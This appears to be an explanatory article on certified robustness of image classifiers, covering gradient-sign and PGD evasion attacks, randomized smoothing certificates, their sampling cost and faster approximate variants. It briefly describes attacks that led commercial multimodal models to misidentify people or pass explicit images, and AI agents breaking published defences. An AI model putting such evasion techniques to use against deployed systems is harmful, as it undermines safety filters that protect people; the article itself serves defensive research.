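# Certified robustness to adversarial examples: randomized smoothing, interval bounds and the size of model they reach

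## What an evasion attack is and what a certificate proves

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that aims to prove, for a given input, that no small change to it can alter a trained model's answer. It addresses evasion attacks, in which an attacker changes an input to a model already in use, but not the model itself, so that the output is wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the proofs come from two methods. Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the model's answers on many noisy copies of the input, and interval bound propagation passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Most of the work is on image classifiers, because a change to an image can be too small to see and still be measured exactly.

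### A panda that became a gibbon

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case of an evasion attack. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the same photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change moved no colour value by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

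The recipe is short. Ordinary training works out how a network's error would change if each weight moved a little. An attacker who has the network works out how the error would change if each pixel value moved a little, and then moves them all the wrong way at once. With $J$ for the error, $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for its true label, the attacker adds

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

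Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can fool a model because their effects add up. Take a neuron that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. This can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because $n$ is around 150,000 for a photograph at GoogLeNet's resolution. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel, so a model can pass any number of tests on noisy images and still be fooled by an attacker.

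The attack still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step above many times and brings the image back within the permitted limit after each one. They ran it on public image encoders, then showed the altered images to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to those models' weights. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or let explicit images through, success rates across six models ranged from 22% to 100%.

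### The ball and the margin

Nobody can prove a theorem about "too faint to notice", so researchers put a distance in its place. An image is a list of numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of those numbers. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. All the images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ make up a ball,

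$$B_{p,\epsilon}(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon\},$$

and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. For an image of only two numbers the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square.

The norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows the attacker to change every number by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows the attacker to change a single number by half the full range if the others stay the same, or to change every number by about 2.3 brightness steps. Radii in the two norms therefore can't be compared directly. For example, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from its centre.

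A classifier gives each class a score, the logit, and answers with the class that has the highest. The logit margin is the score of the true class minus the best score among the rest:

$$m(x') = \min_{i \neq y} \left[ f_y(x') - f_i(x') \right].$$

The margin is positive exactly when the classifier answers $y$. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) both state the verifier's task as a minimization, in which it finds the smallest margin anywhere in the ball and checks that it is above zero. Suppose a network scores a picture 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", its runner-up, so the margin is 1.8. If a verifier can show that the margin falls by no more than 1.5 anywhere in the ball, the answer is "cat" throughout the ball, which is all the certificate proves. A smoothed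 classifier uses vote shares instead of logits, but its certificate also proves that the predicted class is the same everywhere in the ball.

Testing every possible image is infeasible. Even at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to five values, which gives up to $5^{3072}$ images, a number with more than two thousand digits.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

The alternative to proving a model robust is to test it with attacks, and this has a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network but came without a proof. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which attacks use to decide how to change an input, and did not remove the adversarial examples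 themselves. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one. Some of this work no longer needs an expert. In the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of AI agents from the generation of Claude Opus 4 broke 37% of real-world defences, and much stronger models have been released since. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated during training, did survive the 2018 examination. But no number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is robust. As Athalye and colleagues pointed out, an attacker needs to find only one attack that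 works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

### Counting to ten

Researchers report three accuracies for a robust classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the classifier gets right. Attack-tested accuracy is the share it still gets right after a fixed set of strong attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right and for which a verifier has proved robustness at a stated radius.

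The usual fixed set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, put together from four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model and data set. An image survives only if all four fail. Here is how ten imaginary test images might come out:

| Images | Unmodified | After the attacks | Verifier |
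|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | proof found |
| 6 and 7 | right | right | no proof |
| 8 and 9 | right | wrong | no proof |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | proof found, for the wrong class |

The classifier labels nine of the ten images correctly before any attack, so clean accuracy is 90%. Seven stay correct under the attacks, so attack-tested accuracy is 70%. Images 1 to 5 are both correct and certified, so certified accuracy is 50%. Image 10 also has a valid certificate, since the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the ball, but it does not count because that answer is wrong. Images 6 and 7 survive the attacks but have no certificate. Either they are robust and the verifier was too weak to show it, or an adversarial example exists that the attacks missed. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 70%. Li and colleagues likewise describe attacks as approaching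 robust accuracy from above and verifiers as approaching it from below.

The upper figure can be badly off. One recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines a network's internal layers across several noisy resolutions of the image, and scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) averaged out the defence's randomness and aimed their attack at a version without the component that was hiding the gradient. Accuracy fell to 11% on a sample of 100 images. Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of that evaluation had a bug that produced changes ten times larger than the rules allowed, and the team had to correct its results.

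With real networks the lower figure can be just as uninformative. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, compared training methods on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that most papers in this area use. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, adversarial training with PGD gave 88.67% clean accuracy, 72.41% attack-tested accuracy and a certified accuracy of roughly zero. The certified figure is so low because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which does not mean that the network is fragile. A CNN7 that the same team trained to be easier to verify reached 78.82% clean, 67.69% attack-tested (under a slightly different set of attacks) and 64.41% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the PGD-trained network, but its certified accuracy was within about three points of its attack-tested accuracy.

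### Sound, complete and probabilistic

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it can certify every true one. For each of images 6 and 7 in the table, a complete verifier would eventually return either a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier can only report that it found no proof, which may just mean that its bounds are too loose. Complete verification is NP-complete for common kinds of network, and the known methods take time that in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods instead compute a lower bound on the margin, which can be done quickly.

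An unsound verifier is worse than an incomplete one, because its certificates are worthless, while an incomplete verifier only understates how robust a network is. The yearly competition for these tools therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

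A certifier can be unsound even when the theorems behind it are correct, because the theorems concern real numbers, while the certifier is a program that rounds and may have bugs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on how fast their output can change, reports that Tobler and colleagues formally checked a certifier of this type, and that the published implementation of GloRo, an earlier system, had flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, GloRo certified a model as robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but adversarial examples turned up within that radius at an even higher rate.

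Certificates also differ in the certainty of their guarantees. Interval bounds give a deterministic guarantee, so the verifier never certifies an image if the ball contains an adversarial example. Randomized smoothing gives a probabilistic one, because it estimates the vote from a finite number of noisy copies, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. The user sets a limit on the chance of this in advance, often 0.1%, which allows an average of at most ten false certificates over 10,000 test images. The randomness comes only from the verifier's sampling, so an attacker cannot push the chance above that limit by choosing a harder image.

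### Certified training is not training-time certification

An inference-time certificate covers changes to the input of a fixed, trained model. Certified training is a way to get more of these certificates by training the network against a bound on its worst-case error, which makes the network easier to verify. Despite its name, certified training gives no protection against poisoning attacks, in which someone adds bad examples to the training data, because it assumes those data are sound.

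A training-time certificate does address poisoning, by proving that a prediction, or the model's accuracy, would survive every allowed change to the training data. This is much harder to prove, because a poisoned example can influence every weight in the model and, through them, every later prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes inference-time certification as a mature field and training-time certification as comparatively little explored.

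### The test images and the size of the models

Four collections of images account for most published results.

| Data set | Image size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 |
| ImageNet | usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

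How good a given accuracy is depends on the number of classes and on how well ordinary training does on the same dataset. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Mao and colleagues' CNN7, when trained without regard to robustness, reached 91.27% on CIFAR-10 but only 47.96% on Tiny ImageNet, so a certified accuracy in the high twenties on Tiny ImageNet is a better result than it seems.

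A medium-sized model here has roughly one million to one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million. The large language models behind commercial chatbots have far more than one billion.

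## The randomized smoothing certificate and the cost of computing it

Most methods of proving a network robust work through its layers one by one, and they get harder to apply as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, so it works for a network of any design and any size that the user can run thousands of times. However, the certificate covers a new classifier built on top of the network, not the network itself, and each certificate takes a lot of computation.

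### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The starting point is a base classifier $f$, an ordinary network that assigns a class to an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ goes onto every number in the image, independently each time. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon) = c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

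We call the probability of that top class $p$. If $f$ labels 90% of all possible noisy copies "cat", then $g$ answers "cat" and $p$ is 0.9.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical draw of noise has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while a 90% vote certifies changes up to a length of 0.64. A change that small barely shifts the image's noisy copies, so the vote can't change much.

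Lécuyer and colleagues proposed this as a provable defence in 2019, under the name PixelDP, and trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier with it. Their proof used inequalities from differential privacy, the theory of how much a noisy computation can reveal about any one record in its data. Bai Li and three co-authors then obtained a larger radius with tools from information theory. Both radii were smaller than they needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that follows from the vote alone. If $p$ is above one half, $g$ gives the same answer for every change of ℓ2 length less than

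$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 because 90% of normal draws fall below 1.28.

| Share of the vote, $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25σ |
| 80% | 0.84σ |
| 90% | 1.28σ |
| 99% | 2.33σ |
| 99.9% | 3.09σ |

A slightly more general form of the certificate uses the probabilities of both the top class, $p_A$, and the runner-up, $p_B$. The radius is then $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. This form can certify an answer that has no majority. For example, probabilities of 40% and 20% give a radius of 0.29σ. In practice nearly everyone sets $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, which brings back the simple formula. The resulting radius is usually only slightly smaller, because the votes that don't go to the top class tend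 to go to a single rival.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be inaccurate or even random. If $f$ classifies noisy inputs poorly, the certificate is still valid, but its radius is near zero or it certifies the wrong class.

### The worst possible base classifier

The formula comes from a worst-case argument, given here for two classes and a fixed change $\delta$ to the image. The change shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The smoothed classifier still answers "cat" if $f$ labels more than half of the shifted cloud "cat". The proof can use only one fact about $f$, that it labels a fraction $p$ of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the function with this property that labels the smallest fraction of the shifted cloud "cat". If that fraction is still more than half, every function with this property, including $f$, keeps the majority.

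Finding it is a budgeting problem. Each point $z$ has some density in the original cloud and some in the shifted one, and the ratio of shifted to original is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst function must label a fraction $p$ of the original cloud "cat" and as little of the shifted cloud "cat" as possible. It therefore labels the points with the lowest ratio "cat" until they make up a fraction $p$ of the original cloud. These are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The rule of taking the lowest ratios first comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

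For the region behind the boundary to hold a fraction $p$ of the original cloud, the boundary must lie a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in front of $x$. The centre of the shifted cloud is $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to it. The "cat" share of the shifted cloud is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and this is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, a change of length 0.5 can bring the vote down to 61% at worst, and a change of length 0.64 can bring it down to 50%.

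The worst function is itself a possible base classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for any change outside the ball, some base classifier with the same vote shares at $x$ makes the smoothed classifier change its prediction, so the region that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

For a particular network, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input. Let $f$ output "B" in a band centered on zero and "A" everywhere else, with the band's width chosen so that 49% of the noise falls inside it when the input is zero and $\sigma$ is 1. "A" then has a probability of 51%, which certifies a radius of 0.025. But moving the input in either direction puts less of the noise inside the band, so the smoothed classifier returns "A" for every input and the true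 radius is infinite. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### A shorter proof

Later in 2019, two other groups (Levine, Singla and Feizi, and Salman and colleagues) published a more general result that gives the same radius in a few lines. For one class, let $p(x)$ be its share of the vote at $x$, and define

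$$h(x) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x)).$$

The function $h$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so it changes by at most the distance the input moves. The class has a majority wherever $h$ is positive. At the original image $h$ equals $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so the class keeps its majority if the input moves less than that distance. When the top class is compared with a runner-up, its $h$ falls by at most the distance moved and the runner-up's rises by at most the same amount, so the radius is half the difference between their values at the original image.

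The Lipschitz property follows from the worst case above. The vote at $x+\delta$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides and multiplying by $\sigma$ gives $h(x+\delta) \ge h(x) - \|\delta\|_2$, and swapping $x$ and $x+\delta$ gives the bound in the other direction.

The Lipschitz version has the practical advantage of comparing only points inside the certified ball, so $\sigma$ must be constant there but may differ elsewhere. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this to choose a noise level for each input.

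### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, since that would mean integrating over every possible draw of noise. A program has to estimate it from samples, and the estimate must not be too high. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure works like this:

1. Run $f$ on a few noisy copies of the image (they used 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
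2. Run $f$ on a large number $n$ of fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often the guessed class comes up.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on $p$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh samples because a class picked for doing well in one sample tends to look slightly better in that sample than it really is. A wrong guess in step 1 does not weaken the guarantee, because the guessed class then has at most half of the vote and the procedure abstains with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

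Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of $p$ at which a count at least this high would have probability $\alpha$. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies are classified as "cat", the bound is about 0.890 and the radius is 1.23σ, slightly less than the 1.28σ for a true share of 90%.

Papers report an approximate certified accuracy, because a small share of certificates may be false. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for converting it into a true lower bound. With 10,000 test images, $\alpha = 0.001$ and 99.9% confidence in the resulting bound, the correction is about 0.2 percentage points when certified accuracy is around 50%. Most papers leave it out.

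Using the classifier without a certificate takes much less computation. The prediction procedure classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies and compares the counts for the two most frequent classes. It answers only if a split at least that uneven would have probability at most $\alpha$ were the two classes equally likely, and otherwise abstains. If all 100 votes go to two classes and $\alpha$ is 0.001, a split of 67 to 33 is enough and 66 to 34 is not. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images and got 65% right. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1% and got 69% right, so most of the images it had abstained on were ones the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

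The certificate proves that the top class stays on top throughout the ball, but its lead may be tiny near the edge. An attacker who finds a point where the lead is that small can make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time without leaving the certified ball. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the ordinary radius is 0.64, but the worst-case formula guarantees that the top class keeps more than 80% of the vote only within 0.22. With that share, 100 noisy copies are almost always enough to avoid abstaining.

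### Why the published curves drop to zero

Suppose all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label. This is the best result possible, and it still doesn't prove that $p$ is 1. A class with a true share of $p$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$, so the lower bound is the value for which $p^n = \alpha$:

$$\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.99931.$$

Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)$ is about 3.20, no image can have a certified radius above 3.20σ, however robust the classifier is. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this maximum is 0.80. With 100,000 samples, the probability bound rises to 0.99993 and the maximum radius to 3.81σ, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

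| Samples, all agreeing | Largest radius | at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.5 | at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

The published results follow this closely. With 10,000 samples and $\sigma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 0.75 and exactly zero at radius 1.0. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ the figure was 34.8% at radius 1.5 and zero at 2.0, on either side of the ceiling at 1.60. So over a third of the ImageNet test images were within a tenth of the highest radius the sampling allowed, and some of them are probably robust well beyond it. Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 samples and $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, went from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero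 at 2.0. (Their summary table lists 19% at radius 2.0 under $\sigma = 0.5$, which the ceiling of 1.91 rules out. Their detailed table has the same 19% under $\sigma = 1.0$.)

Taking more samples is an inefficient way to raise the maximum certifiable radius. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples that all receive the same label, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Raising $\sigma$ increases the maximum radius without more computation, but the base classifier then has to recognize noisier images, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

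### What a certificate costs

Sun and colleagues timed standard smoothing with 10,000 samples per image at 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images take about 39 hours. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on an older card, with ten times as many samples. The newer setup takes much longer per sample because its base classifier is larger. Each noisy copy goes through a denoising model with 50 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million, while the 2019 experiment used a single 110-layer network.

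Certification takes longer on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image with a ResNet-50, and certified 500 images instead of the whole test set. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that all 50,000 would have taken more than 1,500 hours on the same card. These times may be acceptable for a laboratory measuring a model once, but they are a serious obstacle for a camera or robot that has to certify each decision as it makes it.

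### Stopping early

A fixed number of samples is wasteful when the user only wants to know whether an image is robust at some modest radius. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.25 requires a vote share of 84.1%, and 40 samples are enough to prove that if they all agree. But the ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance. Someone who keeps checking the bound and stops as soon as it is high enough will issue too many false certificates. Voráček's 2024 work on estimation in randomized smoothing addresses this with confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the program can stop at any point.

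*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voráček's method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard procedure's. The speedup depends on how much precision the user gives up. When Park and colleagues ran an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček's with a strict tolerance, it used an average of 7,281 of 10,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image.

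The guarantee is the same as before, with a failure probability of at most $\alpha$ for each image. None of the faster methods below can give a guarantee this strong.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once, on the clean image. It treats the network up to its last layer as linear near that image and calculates how Gaussian noise in the pixels would affect the class scores. Under this approximation, and with an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights, the scores also follow a Gaussian distribution. A second approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts that into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. The program draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution. This takes little compute because each sample is only ten numbers on CIFAR-10.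 The program then puts the resulting share into the usual formula for $R$.

The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds with a compact network.

Lin and colleagues' own results make it hard to accept their claim that the method preserves formal robustness guarantees. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the gap between that distribution and the network's real votes. Their theorem about the gap concerns only the second approximation. It applies when the spread of the scores is small, contains a constant that the procedure never computes, and isn't used to calculate the radius. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but the noise here has a length of about 28.

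In their CIFAR-10 comparison at $\sigma = 0.5$, real sampling certified only 8.4% of images at radius zero for a network trained without noise, meaning that the correct class won a provable majority on 8.4% of them. With 100,000 samples, that figure is very close to the truth. Laplace-bridged smoothing reported 85.4%, so its "lower bound" on the vote share must have been higher than the actual share on about three quarters of the images. The method also did somewhat worse on a network trained with noise, although such a network votes far more consistently. It returns an estimate of robustness from an idealized model of the network, not a certificate for the smoothed classifier.

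### Learning the vote in advance

Park and colleagues do the sampling in advance instead of at prediction time. They run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base classifier, record the votes, and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those votes from the clean image. Each prediction then takes one run of the surrogate instead of 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

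The surrogate's predicted vote share may be too high, so the method subtracts a safety margin from each prediction before computing the radius. The margin is a single number, chosen on a set of held-out images to cover the difference between the surrogate's prediction and a lower bound from real sampling on most of them. Conformal prediction, a general method for turning past errors into guarantees about future ones, then limits the chance that the result is too high for a new image of the same kind.

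Certified accuracy at radius zero fell only slightly, from 70.88% with full sampling to 70.26% on CIFAR-10, and from 27.98% to 27.43% on Tiny ImageNet. The computation saved offsets the preparation after about 50,000 certificates on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These figures match the number of training images in each dataset because preparing one training image takes about as much computation as certifying one input. Compared with methods that already stop early, the surrogate needs around 200,000 certificates to offset its preparation on CIFAR-10.

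The guarantee now limits how often bounds are too high on average over images, not for each image. Whether a bound is too high depends on the image instead of the draw of noise, so an image that fails once will fail every time. The limit is also much looser than the usual 0.1%. It was 25% in the main experiments, for both the surrogate and the sampling methods compared with it, although Park and colleagues also tested limits down to 1%.

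The guarantee also doesn't cover images altered by an attacker, because it assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones. Standard smoothing can certify an altered image like any other, and if the certified radius reaches the original, both images must get the same answer. The surrogate is an ordinary network with no certificate, so an attack might make it predict both a wrong class and a high vote share. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring or recalibration when the inputs change, which would help with a new camera but not much with an attacker.

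### Allowing a fixed share of wrong approvals

Proxy certificates take this last problem into account. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) observe that most inputs to a real system are clean, so a full proof for each one is wasteful. They replace the certificate with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's top score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out images so that, over many future inputs, the share of cases in which the test approves an input whose answer an attacker has flipped is at most $\alpha$.

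This has to hold for altered images even though the held-out ones are clean. Zargarbashi and colleagues get there by applying the smoothing theorem to the error rate of the test. Because the test runs on a noisy copy, a small change to the image can raise its error rate only by a limited amount. In one version of the method, a limit of 5% under attack at radius 0.14 with $\sigma = 0.5$ means aiming for about 2.7% on clean images:

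$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \frac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.027.$$

They tested that setting on ImageNet with a ResNet. Standard smoothing used 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate, and certified 70.1% of images, whether or not the label was correct. The proxy certified 56.1% with one run in addition to the 50 used to choose the label. A combined version computes the full certificate only when the proxy fails to certify an image. It accepted 72.4% of images with an average of 829 runs. This is more than full smoothing certified alone, so some of the images it accepted had failed the sound certificate.

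This guarantee is an average, like the surrogate's, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it does not hold for any particular input, class or group. It also averages over the choice of held-out images, so one unlucky set can give a rate above $\alpha$. For a service that handles a broad stream of images and can tolerate a few errors, a limit of 5% under attack may be good enough with a fortieth of the computation. The guarantee protects much less against an attacker who can choose which image to attack, because the wrong approvals may be concentrated on a few kinds of image that the attacker can look for.

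## Building classifiers that stay accurate under noise

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, but the certified radius depends on how consistently that classifier labels noisy images. A classifier trained only on clean images labels noisy ones very badly. When Lin and colleagues smoothed such a classifier on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, the correct class won a provable majority on 0.4% of test images. Training on noisy images raised this to 56.5%. The radius formula has not changed since 2019, and most of the progress since has come from better base classifiers.

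### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues used the most direct method, Gaussian training. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image every time the image is used, and trains the network to give the correct label. The noise usually has the same $\sigma$ in training as in certification.

Gaussian training improves accuracy on individual noisy copies, but the certificate depends on the vote across all of them. Later methods train for the vote more directly. SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training from Salman and colleagues in 2019, searches for a small change to the image that causes the smoothed classifier to misclassify it, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the changed image. MACER, from Zhai and colleagues in 2020, estimates the certified radius during training and adjusts the weights to increase it, without using an attack.

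Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin proposed in the same year, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right] + \eta\, H\big(\bar f(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x+\delta)$ is the set of probabilities the network gives the classes on one noisy copy, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the copies. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the first term is large when the network's predictions differ between copies. The entropy $H$ is large when the average is spread over several classes. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each term. In practice, two noisy copies of each image are enough, which makes the method fast.

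*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives each method's certified accuracy in percent at $\sigma = 0.5$. It includes CAT-RS, a 2023 method that uses different training losses for easy and hard images.

| Training method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
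| Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |

All four later methods certify more images than Gaussian training at radius 0.5 and above, but classify fewer correctly at radius 0.

### Why the average certified radius misleads

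The last column is the average certified radius over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero. Many papers use it to rank training methods, and by this measure CAT-RS is about a third better than Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

In the main example from Sun and colleagues, a classifier that ignores the image has a higher average radius than one that gets every image right. Half of the test images are cats, half are dogs, and $\sigma$ is 1. The first classifier always answers "cat". All its noisy votes agree, so every cat gets the largest radius the sampling allows. With 100,000 samples that is 3.81, and the average over cats and dogs is 1.91. The second classifier gets every image right with 90% of the vote, which gives an average radius of at most 1.28. Sun and colleagues prove that the first classifier's average grows without limit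 as the number of samples increases.

With small samples, the ranking can reverse more than once. The useless classifier is ahead with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), behind with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and ahead again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909).

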